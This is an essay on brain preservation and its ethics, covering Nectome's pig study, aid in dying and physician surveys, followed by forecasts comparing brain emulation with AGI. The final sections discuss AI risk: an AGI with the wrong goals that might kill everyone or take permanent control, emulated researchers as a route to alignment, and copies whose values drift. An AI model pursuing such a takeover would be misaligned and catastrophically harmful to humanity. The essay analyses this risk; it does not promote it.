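Nectome released the results in March 2026. The surgeons waited for a pig's heart to stop, put a tube into it, washed out the blood and pumped in fixative, then antifreeze. According to the abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, the resulting brains are traceable throughout, and the washout has to start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Song's work with rats had suggested a limit of 12 minutes. Her fastest surgery on a pig took four and a half minutes, so a skilled team could have several minutes to spare.

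The study used five pigs, and the first two attempts failed. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Clark, 2026), a repost of a New Scientist article, attributes these failures to delay. Perfusion began about 18 minutes after death in those attempts, and the cells were clearly damaged. Starting just under 14 minutes after death gave excellent results. Online critics who read the paper instead blame misplaced tubes for the failures.

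If the delay ruined the first two brains, the study gives some support for a limit between 14 and 18 minutes. If misplaced tubes ruined them, the study provides little evidence about what happens after 14 minutes, and the real limit could be longer. Misplaced tubes might worry a customer more, though, because a surgeon who makes that mistake on a person has only a few minutes to correct it and can't start over with another subject, as the researchers could with pigs.

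Critics also object to the sample size, the lack of published measurements and the claim about whole brains. Three successes in a row are encouraging, but a procedure that worked only half the time would still produce three in a row one time in eight. The researchers judged each brain from small samples, because nobody can image an entire pig brain in that much detail. Even if preservation was good in every sample, a blocked vessel could have spoiled a region between the samples.

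Nectome's staff did the study and the company will earn money if people believe it, so outside checks matter. Andrew Critch, co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song preserve a rat. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to imitate the time surgery on a person would take. Critch chose slices at random, had a laboratory at Berkeley image them and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged the quality excellent and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received. The test was fair and there was a real chance that Nectome would fail it, but it involved one rat and no surgery under time pressure.

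No one has yet shown this quality in a human brain. In 2018, Hayworth set out a standard under which a company should test its full procedure on animals or donated human bodies, and publish the results for doctors to review, before offering it to patients. After Harms's visit, a scientist at Sparks, a competitor, replied that no organisation had met this standard, including Sparks. All the practitioners who answered thought there was at least an even chance that someone would demonstrate this quality in several human brains by 2040.

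### Working within the law on aid in dying

Medical aid in dying is legal in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., according to *Media Kit 2026* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Death with Dignity. New York and Illinois are among the most recent to legalize it. Nectome chose Oregon, which no longer limits aid in dying to its residents, as Compassion & Choices' *About Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* explains.

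Under the company's plan, a terminally ill volunteer would donate their body and brain for research. A doctor independent of the company would decide whether to prescribe the medication. The surgeons would wait nearby but could begin only once the person was legally dead. The plan needs no new law, because the death, the donation and the treatment of a dead body are all already legal.

Combining aid in dying with commercial brain preservation is new, though. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports ethicists' concerns that this could strain the purpose of the law and make consent harder to judge. Legislators designed aid in dying for people who want to avoid a bad death, but some of Nectome's customers might see the procedure as their best chance to go on living. A doctor who checks only that a patient is terminally ill and understands that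 the medication is fatal could miss a serious misunderstanding about what happens afterwards.

Starting preservation before the heart stops would remove the time pressure. Organ transplants raise a similar question. *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (Stein, 2026) covers a dispute over whether patients who choose euthanasia should be able to die by having their vital organs removed. The usual rule is that donors must be dead first, which protects patients from surgeons who want their organs. Preservation differs because it is meant to benefit the patient, but it may not save anyone, while organ donation reliably does.

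Nectome's results weaken the case for changing this rule. If its method works as well after death as before, starting earlier gives patients little more than a margin for error. If the method works less well after death, the company shouldn't be promising high quality under the present law. More animal experiments could show the size of the difference, and lawmakers should see the results before they allow surgeons to operate on someone whose heart is still beating.

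### What doctors and practitioners think

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. They belonged to an online platform that pays doctors to answer surveys, and 150 of them worked in primary care.

The 25.5% figure was the physicians' median estimate for an unusually good hypothetical case. An elderly patient with a sound mind has a cardiac arrest, and a team preserves him within minutes. Scans and biopsies show intact structure down to the synapses, including where important molecules are. The physicians estimated the chance that enough information about his memory and personality remained for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future.

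They were more willing to permit preservation than to believe in it.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Give a dying patient blood thinners to improve later preservation | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| Preserve someone after death through medical aid in dying | 68% | 11.4% |
| Start after that patient is unconscious but before cardiac arrest | 44.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining 26.9% took neither side on the last proposal, so it had more supporters than opponents but not a majority. The survey's wording may have raised support a little. Physicians read that waiting could significantly harm the preservation and that the patient's death was inevitable and imminent, but they read nothing about any risk that a company might press a patient to go ahead. Physicians who discussed the end of life more often were slightly more likely to support an early start (a correlation of 0.18).

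Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that sells cryopreservation, and Andrew McKenzie works for Sparks. The third, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, has written a book arguing for preservation. They published their exact questions, and a median as low as 25.5% doesn't look like promotion. But they sometimes interpret the data more favorably than it warrants. They write that the "vast majority" of doctors considered preservation ethically equivalent to other experimental treatments, but 67.6% chose one of the two answers closest to that view, and the more popular of those answers was that preservation and other experimental treatments are similarly problematic.

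The practitioners in the 2025 survey were more hopeful about the biology. On average, they gave a 38% chance that preservation would fail to keep enough information even if everything was done right, which implies a 62% chance that it would keep enough.

| Who answered | Chance that ideal preservation keeps enough information |
|---|---|
| 334 US physicians | 25.5% (median) |
| Neuroscientists in an earlier survey by the same three researchers | 40% (median) |
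| 22 preservation practitioners | 62% (average) |

The questions weren't identical, but the order is what you would expect if people who believe in preservation go to work in it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. They sent their questionnaire to 46 people through their own networks and a preservation conference, and their team included a co-founder of Nectome, two staff members of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Kendziorra. I wouldn't dismiss the 62% for that reason alone, since practitioners also know the most about the method, but the physicians' figure is a better starting point for a cautious patient.

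### How small the overall chance is

The 25.5% is not a chance of living again. The information has to survive, someone has to use it to revive the person, and the person who wakes has to be her. Suppose there is a 50% chance of revival if the information survives, and a 50% chance that the revived person is the same person. Both of these numbers are purely illustrative. Then:

0.255 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.064, or about 6%.

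Using the practitioners' 62% instead of the physicians' 25.5% raises the result from 6% to about 16%. Both results assume nearly perfect preservation. If a customer has only a one-in-five chance of that, perhaps because she plans to wait for a natural death far from any provider, the 6% falls to a little over 1%.

This multiplication works because each number assumes that the previous step succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues warn against doing the same with the practitioners' estimates for eleven things that could go wrong, because those answers are closely linked. For example, if revival turns out to be easy, several of the dangers become less likely together. The average estimates included a 36% chance that a customer would die too far from the provider, 34% that nobody would notice the death in time, 33% that the storage organisation would fail and 32% that humanity would die out first.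 Multiplying the chances of escaping all eleven would give about 2%, but that figure ignores the links between them.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare their 25.5% figure with survival rates in emergency medicine. About 22% of people who receive resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted, and 7.8% survive emergency surgery to open the chest. The comparison is misleading because these are measured survival rates, while 25.5% is an opinion about one step in a process nobody has completed. The researchers partly concede this, noting that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Emergency patients also have almost nothing to lose, while someone who dies early to be preserved gives up time she would certainly have had.

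A seller can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile by promising a long enough second life. A 6.4% chance of 100 good years is worth about six years on average, and the same chance of 1,000 years is worth 64, but nobody can check either promise. Even on these fairly hopeful assumptions, the person gets nothing back about 94% of the time. So preservation may be reasonable when death is coming anyway, but it is a poor reason to die sooner.

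### The case for cryothanasia

The philosophers Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg invented the word "cryothanasia" for ending a terminally ill patient's life to preserve the patient for possible revival. In *Euthanasia and cryothanasia* (2017), they argue that it differs ethically from euthanasia because its purpose is to extend the patient's life. Objections to euthanasia therefore needn't apply, and a country could permit cryothanasia while banning euthanasia.

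The argument is strongest against people who oppose euthanasia because it gives up on life, since a patient who asks for cryothanasia is hoping to live. She is like someone who accepts a dangerous operation because the alternative is certain death, and respect for her autonomy seems to support letting her take the risk. It would be odd for a law to allow euthanasia but forbid cryothanasia.

This argument is weaker against people who object to killing itself. Many of them accept that a doctor may give a dying patient strong pain relief that could shorten her life, because the doctor intends the relief and not the death. A surgeon could similarly say he intends only to preserve the brain's structure. But fixation preserves the structure by permanently stopping all brain activity, which is hard to describe as a side effect, at least until somebody can restart the brain or run an upload of it.

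The purpose of extending life also can't justify cryothanasia if success is too unlikely. A doctor who removed a patient's heart, sincerely hoping that prayer would restart it, would still have killed the patient. Cryothanasia is supported by better evidence than that, but people who accept Minerva and Sandberg's reasoning still have to say what chance of revival is enough. If the chance is 6% or less, lawmakers have good reason to rely on the existing rules for aid in dying rather than create an exception for preservation. A successful upload of an animal from a fixed brain, with its memories intact, would strengthen the case considerably.

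### False hope and pressure on the dying

Some physicians in the 2025 survey worried that preservation would give patients false hope, while others thought the hope itself was a kindness. One question described a terminally ill patient who was terrified of "ceasing to exist forever" and felt much better knowing that preservation was available. In that case, 58.1% agreed that discussing preservation and helping the patient get it could be compassionate care. But the patient in the question already understood that the odds were uncertain.

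A provider could avoid most of the problem of false hope by stating exactly what it has shown. Nectome can say that it has preserved fine structure in a few animals soon after death. Its chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, goes further and thinks the method may keep all the information needed for revival. João Pedro de Magalhães, a researcher on ageing at the University of Birmingham, doubts that this would save anyone, because "even a perfect copy of my mind would still be a different entity". He directs a company developing rival methods of cryopreservation, but many philosophers with no financial interest agree with him. Customers should hear both views before paying.

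Money adds to the pressure. Harms reports that Nectome was offering early buyers a place for as little as $20,000 until the end of April 2026, nominally 92% off, which implies a full price of about $250,000. Discount deadlines are normal in retail but uncomfortable here, especially if the buyer is ill. Relatives may have their own interests. Some will want the dying person preserved whatever it costs, and others will worry that the fee reduces their inheritance.

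Patients face pressure to die early even if the preservation company behaves perfectly, because preservation works best when death is scheduled and a surgical team is present. Those who wait for a natural death have to accept worse odds. To reduce this pressure, patients should be able to cancel at any time for a full refund, nobody who profits from the procedure should discuss its timing with them, and an independent doctor should ask whether they would still choose aid in dying if preservation weren't available. A patient who says no is giving up life for a very speculative benefit, so the doctor should stop and discuss the decision with them.

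Improving preservation after a natural death is a better long-term answer. It would help everyone who dies somewhere without an aid-in-dying law, or who objects to using one, and it would remove the advantage of dying early. Allowing blood thinners for patients already close to death is a modest first step that most of the physicians supported. The drugs carry a small risk of bleeding, and no authority has formally settled whether a doctor may prescribe a drug purely to improve preservation after death.

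### Dementia

Preservation after a natural death is least useful to some of the people with the most reason to want it, such as those with dementia. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses for years before it kills, so much of what made a patient who she was may already be gone when she dies, however quickly technicians preserve her brain.

The law doesn't help her earlier either. In *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia*, Gilbert (2026) points out that people who want to avoid late-stage dementia don't qualify for medical aid in dying. US laws generally require a patient to have no more than six months to live and still be able to make the decision. People in the early stages of dementia can decide but are expected to live for years, and by their last six months they have usually lost the capacity to decide.

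A lawmaker could close this gap by letting people leave instructions in advance, but those instructions may conflict with what the person later wants. Suppose a retired teacher, hoping to save her memories, writes that she wants to be preserved once she stops recognising her daughter. When that happens, she enjoys music and her lunch, seems to like her life, and shows no wish to die. Ending her life against her apparent wishes, for a small chance of restoring someone she no longer remembers being, would be very hard to justify.

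Allowing people to choose preservation in the early stages of dementia would avoid that conflict, but they would lose good years for a benefit that is, at present, uncertain. Better treatments for dementia would help these patients more than any change in preservation law, and would also protect the information that a later scan needs.

### Whether scanning a healthy person would be killing

A healthy person who asks for preservation today would give up decades of life for about a 6% chance of success, and no doctor should agree to it. The decision will be harder if destructive uploading later works well enough that the copies pass every test.

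No test can then show whether the upload is the same person, and so whether the surgeon has moved the patient to a computer or killed a healthy woman and left a program with her memories. The woman in the earlier example gave herself about a 31% chance of surviving even a technically perfect upload, so by her estimate the surgeon would more likely than not be killing her. Surgeons do operate on healthy people who want to donate a kidney, but only because the risk of death is tiny.

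Someone who puts autonomy first might reply that the risk is hers to take, since people may climb dangerous mountains and competent patients may refuse treatment that would save them. But uploading, unlike climbing, requires someone else to do something that will certainly destroy her brain. In most legal systems, a victim's consent is no defence to homicide, partly because courts can't easily tell after the death whether it was free and informed. The upload's approval wouldn't show that the original person had survived, since the upload would approve either way.

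Lawmakers would also have to reconcile homicide law with the upload's legal status. If an upload keeps a woman's house and marriage because the law regards it as the same person, a prosecutor will struggle to argue that the surgeon who scanned her killed her. If the scan counts as homicide, the upload looks like a new person who has taken her property. A legislature could avoid this conflict by letting the upload take over her property and marriage as a practical arrangement, much as one company can take over another's contracts, without claiming that she survived.

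Wrongly allowing healthy people to upload would be worse than wrongly forbidding it. If uploading preserves people, those forbidden to upload while healthy can still do so at the end of their lives, and they lose only the benefits of uploading sooner, unless they die suddenly. But if uploading kills people, healthy people who are allowed to do it lose the rest of their lives. A sensible legislature would therefore start with the preserved brains of people who had consented and died naturally, then consider patients in their last days, and leave healthy adults until last.

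## Estimating whether emulation or AGI comes first

Someone who has her brain preserved this year would like to know when it might be emulated. The answer depends largely on AGI, which could shorten the remaining work on emulation from decades to a few years. She therefore needs a forecast for each technology and a way to compare them.

### Forecasts for emulation

In an older forecast, Anders Sandberg gave a median of 2064 for human emulation, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. The most detailed recent estimates are Maximilian Schons's, published in Asimov Press in 2026.

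| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | How far off he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or small fish, under a million neurons | 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 more years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, 10 times the cost |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and both depend on first succeeding with a smaller brain. If his longer delays are right, a human emulation will arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, so Sandberg's 2064 is still a reasonable middle estimate.

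The budgets assume that software will soon do almost all the proofreading and that equipment will get much cheaper. Schons estimates that at today's equipment prices the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole human emulation. For the smallest brains, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a somewhat higher cost, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and forecasts results within the decade. The mouse date looks more doubtful, because researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years just to map a mouse brain, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT.

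Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. An upload of a particular person would come later than the date he gives.

Eon's founders give much earlier dates. In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross said that moving minds to the cloud was 5 to 10 years away, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). The newsletter AInauten reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, a pitch that appears to be a draft, schedules the first uploads of terminally ill patients and early adopters for the plan's second year. Each upload would take four months and cost $7 million, with the price falling to $100,000 by year six.

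These dates deserve little weight. Eon was raising money when Wissner-Gross gave his, and investors are unlikely to fund a start-up that expects to deliver its product in 2064. Schons thinks that even after the first human connectome, each further one would cost tens of billions at today's prices, more than a thousand times Eon's opening price for a complete upload. Eon lists Sandberg as an adviser, but that doesn't mean he shares its timetable. A similar promise has also failed before. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recalls that the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in 2009 to produce a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years.

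### Forecasts for AGI

Forecasts for AGI range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

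Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an unusually exact definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. It must also be on sale. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047.

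The panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, may already underestimate how fast AI is improving. The experts expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that he changed his mind within three months. One reason was the finding by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI was doing research. Another was that AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize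 problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why.

Some forecasters expect AGI even sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

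Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it can, ten years of progress might fit into six months, but Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is still too weak. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert similarly expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of research, but doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in kind.

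These dates also change a lot. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), in 2023 and 2024 forecasters moved their dates earlier, in 2025 mostly later, and in 2026 earlier again. A plan that depends on AGI arriving in a particular year will probably need revising.

### Comparing two uncertain dates

Comparing medians can show which technology is more likely to come first, but not how much more likely. With a median of 2050 for AGI and 2064 for emulation, AGI is expected first, but either could easily come 20 years earlier or later than its median.

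One way to estimate the chance that emulation wins is to divide the future into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that emulation arrives in it by the chance that AGI arrives later. If both arrive in the same period, count half. Then add up the results:

P(emulation first) = Σ eᵢ × (Lᵢ + ½aᵢ)

Here eᵢ and aᵢ are the chances that emulation and AGI arrive in period i, and Lᵢ is the chance that AGI arrives after that period or never. Forecasters have to estimate eᵢ by assuming that AGI hasn't arrived yet, because if AGI helped develop emulation, AGI would already have come first.

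| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 | Chance generic emulation is first | Chance personal emulation is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic human emulation | 1% | 15% | 50% | 80% | | |
| Emulation of a particular person | 0% | 5% | 25% | 60% | | |
| AGI, expert panel | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 37% | 24% |
| AGI, close to Erdil's median | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 17% | 10% |
| AGI, close to Patel's view | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 6% | 3% |

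The panel's row scales its date estimates by its 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The emulation rows are illustrative guesses, with the generic one set close to Sandberg's median. The last two rows are also mostly guesses. Only the 50% comes from Erdil, and the final row assumes a one-in-five chance that Patel is wrong by nine years or more.

For example, generic emulation has a 14% chance of arriving between 2039 and 2050. On the panel's dates, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving after 2050 and a 20% chance of arriving in the same period. Counting half of that 20% as cases where emulation comes first, the period adds 0.14 × (0.6 + 0.1), or about 10 percentage points, to the total of 37%.

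That total is higher than most discussions of uploading suggest. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds essentially no overlap between the dates for emulation and AGI. That conclusion follows if AGI is probably 5 to 10 years away, as its author believes, but not if the expert panel is right.

Even so, 37% is probably too high. The calculation treats the two dates as independent, but slow AI progress would delay both, because emulation needs AI to trace neurons. The panel also answered before most of this year's evidence of faster AI progress appeared. A 5–10% chance that emulation of a particular person comes before AGI seems about right.

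### Why AGI is ahead and what could change that

An AI researcher can test an idea on a computer overnight, while a neuroscientist often has to grow, preserve and image tissue first. AI research also gets far more money. By the memo's estimate, the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on it, several thousand times the low tens of millions spent on emulation.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that progress towards emulation may help AGI arrive first, because researchers will learn to emulate useful parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole one.

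In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Most of them also thought a brain simulation could be conscious, so they presumably didn't expect a working human emulation before AGI either. But Caviola and Saad warn that respondents may have answered this way partly because they were confident that AGI was close and less sure when digital minds would arrive.

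A long halt to AI development could let emulation come first. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists one proposal for a halt, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. But even on Schons's optimistic date, a halt would have to last more than 20 years, or 40 to 70 if his longer delays apply. Every country able to build AGI would have to take part.

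The terms of the halt would also affect whether emulation came first. Emulation needs AI to trace neurons, and running each person takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. A treaty that limited large data centres could therefore delay both emulation and AGI, unless it exempted emulation.

The other possibility is to spend as much on emulation as companies now spend on AI. The memo's author thinks hundreds of billions of dollars would bring the date forward meaningfully but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI. The money would also take time to have an effect, because the field is so small and new specialists need years of training.

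### How long emulation would take after AGI

If AGI comes first, it should bring emulation much closer, though the memo estimates that a human emulation would still take about a year or more. It assumes that superintelligent AI makes tracing and proofreading nearly free and designs much better experiments, which leaves three steps that depend on living or preserved tissue.

The first step is to work out the learning rules. Researchers grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, fix them with chemicals and measure the molecules inside. Fixing kills the neuron, so researchers can measure each one at only one moment and need many to see how a neuron's state changes. A batch takes one to three months to mature. If one batch is enough to find the rules and a second confirms them, this step takes three to six months. If researchers need three or four batches, it takes six to twelve months.

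The staff next run a trial on a mouse, scanning its brain, running the emulation and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's. About 80 of the fast microscopes the memo assumes could image a mouse brain in a month, so most of the uncertainty is about correcting an emulation that behaves wrongly. The staff would have to find out whether the scan missed a molecule, the images were too coarse or the learning rules were wrong, then fix the fault and try again.

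The last step is the human scan. Before imaging, each block of brain has to go through the chemical stages of expansion microscopy. Several of these stages take 4 to 12 hours, and buying more equipment doesn't make the chemicals soak in faster. The memo estimates that all the chemical preparation would take at least several weeks.

| Step | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the learning rules | 3 months | 12 months |
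| Test the method on mice | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total, one after another | 7 months | 20 months |

The memo's very optimistic case is roughly six months, which would require some steps to overlap. It also requires about $10 billion of equipment and success on the first attempt at everything.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

Emulation might arrive sooner if computer simulations of molecules could replace most of the experiments on neurons. A simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. A superintelligence could reduce that cost by improving the software, whereas experiments would still have to wait for neurons to mature. Researchers would probably still grow at least one batch of neurons to check the simulated results.

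AI systems a little short of AGI could also start the work, so that some of it would be finished when AGI arrived. A laboratory in a hurry could even begin the human scan before the mouse trials were over, which would be reckless because nobody can repeat a destructive scan.

A superintelligence might find a completely different way to scan a brain. The memo's author doubts this, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from details about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. This is a good reason to expect scanning to remain a large physical job, but a weaker reason to expect it to take any particular number of months.

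The reasons to expect a longer wait are stronger. The memo measures the wait from AGI but relies on superintelligence to remove the other obstacles. Superintelligence would follow AGI quickly if Patel is right, but if Lambert is right, AI as good as a professional could exist for many years without any AI that can solve neuroscience in a few months.

Manufacturing could cause another delay. Imaging a human brain in two months would take about 96,000 of the fast microscopes. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year, and the fast ones don't yet have high enough resolution. Factories could start building them during the earlier steps, but the method wouldn't yet have worked on a mouse.

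The time needed to work out the learning rules may be the hardest part to predict. The full rules aren't known for even one type of neuron. The memo's cost estimates are about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million, but the memo doesn't settle how many are needed. Neurons in a dish may also follow different rules from neurons in a brain.

Careful testing would take longer than two to four months if researchers watched a mouse and its emulation side by side for half a year, although they could shorten this by recording the living mouse in advance and running the emulation faster than real time. They might also insist on emulating a monkey before a human. If the monkey trials took as long as the mouse trials, the total would rise to between 9 and 24 months.

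Two or three years after AGI is therefore a better planning assumption than one year, and the gap could be longer if superintelligence is slow to follow. This is only an estimate of when emulation becomes possible. Someone would still have to want it enough to pay for it, and AGI might have more profitable or urgent uses.

Emulation could first become possible on the date researchers would achieve it without AGI or the date of AGI plus the delay, whichever comes sooner. With a three-year delay, AGI in 2030 would make emulation possible in 2033. That falls within Wissner-Gross's range, so his forecast could come true even if Eon's plan fails. AGI in 2040 would make emulation possible in 2043, and AGI in 2050 would make it possible in 2053, a few years after Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. A brain preserved this year would wait at least 7 years in the first case, at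 least 17 in the second and up to 27 in the third.

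## Deciding which order would be safer

AGI will probably arrive before emulation, but governments could try to reverse the order by holding AGI back. The main reason to consider this is that an AGI far more capable than people might kill everyone or take permanent control if it had the wrong goals. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the right goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and some think emulated people would have the best chance of solving it.

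### The case for emulation first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Salamon and Shulman argue that we would know fairly well what to expect from emulations. An engineered mind could have an enormous range of goals, and its designers would have to give it goals from the small part of that range that people could live with. A faithful copy of a decent person would start with such goals.

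Mistakes with emulations might also be less dangerous. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that brains tolerate small faults and that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. He also notes that none of the billions of existing human-level minds has taken over the world, so the first emulation probably wouldn't either.

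Once a trusted researcher was running as software, technicians could copy her and speed her up. Salamon and Shulman say that the United States had a four-year lead over the next country in building the atomic bomb. If a project had the same lead in emulation and could run its researchers at 1,000 times normal speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time before a rival caught up. Eth adds that fast emulations could give an AI much more feedback about human values than living people could.

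The extra thinking time would help more with theory than with experiments. A training run that takes three months would feel like 250 years to someone thinking 1,000 times faster, unless the computers doing the training got faster too.

Salamon and Shulman don't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could invent AGI faster than biological ones. They hope that emulated researchers would do it more carefully. Researchers who expect to live for centuries have more to lose from a reckless race, and having become software themselves, they may find it easier to believe that technology can change everything.

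### Whether a copy would keep the person's values

All of this assumes that the copy is accurate. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that copying someone's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work. A company could therefore have a profitable emulated engineer before it had a trustworthy one, and might see little reason to keep improving the emulation.

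*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes one way this could happen. If scientists don't know the brain's learning rules, they may fill the gaps with machine learning and train the model until it works. The result could resemble the person for 30 seconds at a time but become less human as the substitute rules changed it. Training would make it more capable but not necessarily more like the person, because usefulness is much easier to measure than human decency.

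Months of testing would catch some of these faults. Running the emulation at five times normal speed would fit six months of its experience into about five weeks. But a team trying to finish before a rival builds AGI would be tempted to skip even five weeks of testing.

A perfect copy could also change. It would have far more power than the original and would be cut off from ordinary human life, so the original's good behaviour as a university professor, for example, would be weak evidence of how the copy would behave. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts this risk but still says a true emulation would be worth having, given the danger from AGI. Eth expects the public to insist on ethical volunteers, and he thinks emulations would avoid editing themselves into people they didn't want to be. That seems reasonable for the first few emulations, which would get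 a lot of attention, but less so once companies can choose emulations for profit.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests a way to keep copies trustworthy that would be impossible with living staff. An employer would save one version of a person and test its copies thoroughly, including in staged situations that the copies believed were real. The employer would use each approved copy briefly, delete it before its values could drift, and then start a fresh one.

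The method would work just as well for a dictator. Shulman describes an army, police force and bureaucracy made up of copies of one loyal person, with perhaps one copy watching each resident. A new copy would replace each one before it grew disillusioned, so the dictatorship might never end.

He calls a group of copies a superorganism if its members are willing to die for its shared aims, and he argues that superorganisms would be more willing to fight. Suppose a country could destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies once it had enough computers.

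The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that shared values are expensive to maintain. Copies diverge as they learn different jobs, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. He thinks property rights and contracts would give emulations most of the benefits of cooperation more cheaply. Hanson is probably right about business, but a dictator would need a police force to be obedient more than very efficient. Cost is a better reason not to expect such a force soon. At 20,000 chips per emulation, a force of one million would need 20 billion chips.

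Shulman also thinks uploading might make a treaty on dangerous AI much easier to enforce. Two countries that distrusted each other could inspect one another's laboratories with joint teams of copies, then reset the copies so that they couldn't take secrets home.

### Stolen copies

The trusted researcher's values offer little protection if somebody steals her upload. The thief could threaten a copy, delete it if it refused to help, and try again with a fresh one until something worked. Each new copy would remember none of the earlier attempts, so it couldn't learn to resist them.

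Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks fairly safe if owners can protect their computers, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take over computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research, but they think publishing methods could make emulation more dangerous if computers can't be secured.

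They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower chips would make its effects more gradual. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for emulated safety researchers. If chips are slow and expensive enough to keep the change gradual, the few emulations they can run can't do much research. Chips cheap enough to run millions of fast researchers could also run millions of fast soldiers, thieves and competing workers.

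### Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of a world where emulation comes first. Hanson assumes that companies can cheaply copy emulated people, whom he calls "ems", and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

Wages fall because companies can copy workers. If renting the hardware for an em costs $1 an hour and its work earns $50, companies will keep making copies until competition drives the wage down towards $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an em once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. Living workers can't survive on those wages, so they lose their jobs.

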